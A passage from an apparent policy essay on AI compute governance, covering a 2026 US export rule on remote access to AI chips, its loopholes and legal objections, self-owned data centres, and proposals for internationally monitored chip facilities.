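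At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, 758 H100s would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is more than 130 times lower than the cluster threshold in the 2023 order. The supplier only needs to know how many chips the restricted customers can use, so nobody has to measure a training run or distinguish training from inference. This makes the rule much easier to check than a limit on FLOP, but it also covers many customers who are not training anything.

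Splitting the chips among several buildings does not necessarily avoid the limit, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these include digitally linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. But if a customer used 40 sites with 750 H100s each, 30,000 in total, an operator at one site might know nothing about the other 39. If the customer linked the sites with its own software, the operators would find out only if they noticed the traffic or the customer told them.

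Suppliers therefore have to obtain the data centre's own KYC checks on its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted parties own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before selling. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. This gives cloud providers part of the verifier's role that Heim and colleagues proposed, and they risk losing their chip supply if they don't perform it.

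A foreign data centre that starts serving restricted customers above the limit needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years ago. Those already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Under an earlier rule, from January 2026, exporters of certain chips had to list intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

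Two gaps in the rule could matter for training runs. It covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that the government will clarify this. The rule also exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Such a customer could claim the exemption for many thousands of chips. Someone would then have to verify that none of them trained a language model, which is again the problem of workload classification, and the customer would have a strong reason to disguise the work.

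ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power its developers can use for frontier models. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops would set China's frontier compute back slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and about half the spread in its results comes from uncertainty about how much rented compute the rule will stop. Chinese customers already rent chips through intermediaries, and BIS will have to decide about a hundred more licence applications a year.

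### Legal objections to compulsory reporting

The remote-access rule may exceed the department's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to tell cloud companies that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. A court might question why BIS supported the bill if it already had that authority.

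BIS can defend the part of the rule that regulates what happens to American chips after export and treats a change of use as a new transfer. It is less convincing when it claims that renting most of a data centre's capacity to a Chinese company has been illegal since 2023. BIS has asked companies that did this to report themselves, although many of them had relied on its earlier advice.

Rules that require information from developers raise questions about who would collect it, how they would keep it secure, and whether giving it to the government would violate privacy rights or expose trade secrets. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) discusses these questions and recommends collecting only what the rule needs, such as whether a run has passed a threshold, and not the training data.

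Bernabei and colleagues compare compulsory monitoring through chip firmware with the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone, and no court decided whether the government could compel such help. The comparison fits firmware better than cloud records. Apple would have had to help break its own product's security, while a provider that reports chip-hours hands over a number it already calculates for billing. A provider that had to run a classifier on its customers' telemetry, or copy samples of their work, would have a stronger objection than one that only reports chip-hours.

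Bernabei and colleagues also thought companies might resist less than privacy critics expected, because the largest American developers had already made voluntary safety commitments. But those commitments apply only to the companies that made them, and they don't determine what the law can require.

### Operators that own their chips

A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep a record. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own compute provider, so that it could not avoid the rules by calling its training internal use. This closes the legal gap, but the company would still be reporting on its own behaviour, probably from its scheduler's log, and its report would be no more trustworthy than that log.

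Chip manufacturers have independent records of what they sold to the company, and the electricity supplier has records of how much power the site used. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A site with 30,000 H100s draws roughly 30 megawatts, so the electricity figures would expose a false declaration if its owner had reported only 10,000 chips or said that most of them were idle, but not if the owner admitted to using all the chips and described training as inference.

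A government can require a domestic company to admit inspectors, protect employees who report false records, and prosecute the managers responsible. These measures probably constrain a private owner more than any monitoring software the owner installs. They offer little protection when the owner is a government or has a government's support.

### Monitored facilities

One proposal for rival states is to move chips to places where inspectors can watch them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require countries to gather every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities under international monitoring. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Smaller clusters could stay where they are because even 16 H100s would need about five years to reach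 that total.

Gathering the chips in one place makes the other checks much easier. Inspectors can count the chips, trace the cables, install power meters and network taps, and compare the results with the scheduler's log. They can also prevent the operator from adding unlogged servers or secretly removing chips. If the parties agree to suspend a run, someone on site can disconnect the power, so the chips don't need a licence or remote switch. Inspectors still cannot tell what a legitimate-looking job computes just by being on site, so they would need some combination of classifiers, current probes and repeated calculations to find out.

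Housing the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's data would take about 2,000 sites with 10,000 chips each, or 200 with 100,000 each. Fewer sites would require fewer inspectors, but each would be a more valuable target for spies or an attack. Countries would also have to decide where to put smaller states' chips. If most of these chips ended up in a few powerful countries, their owners would face the same risk of a foreign shutdown as under offline licensing.

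A limit of 16 chips would affect far more people than the rules on frontier training discussed so far. Two ordinary eight-GPU servers reach it, and universities and medium-sized companies often have more. A higher limit would exempt them but could let developers combine small clusters over the internet. With a limit of 1,000 H100s, for example, ten separate clusters just below it could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, provided they could train efficiently over slow links.

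Negotiation could take longer than construction. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the nuclear precedent took eleven years, from the first American plans for international control in 1946 to the start of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. A country could open its own large clusters to inspectors sooner, but it would give up secrecy while its rivals kept theirs. It would also have to convince its rivals that it had no undeclared clusters, which inspectors at the declared sites could not confirm.
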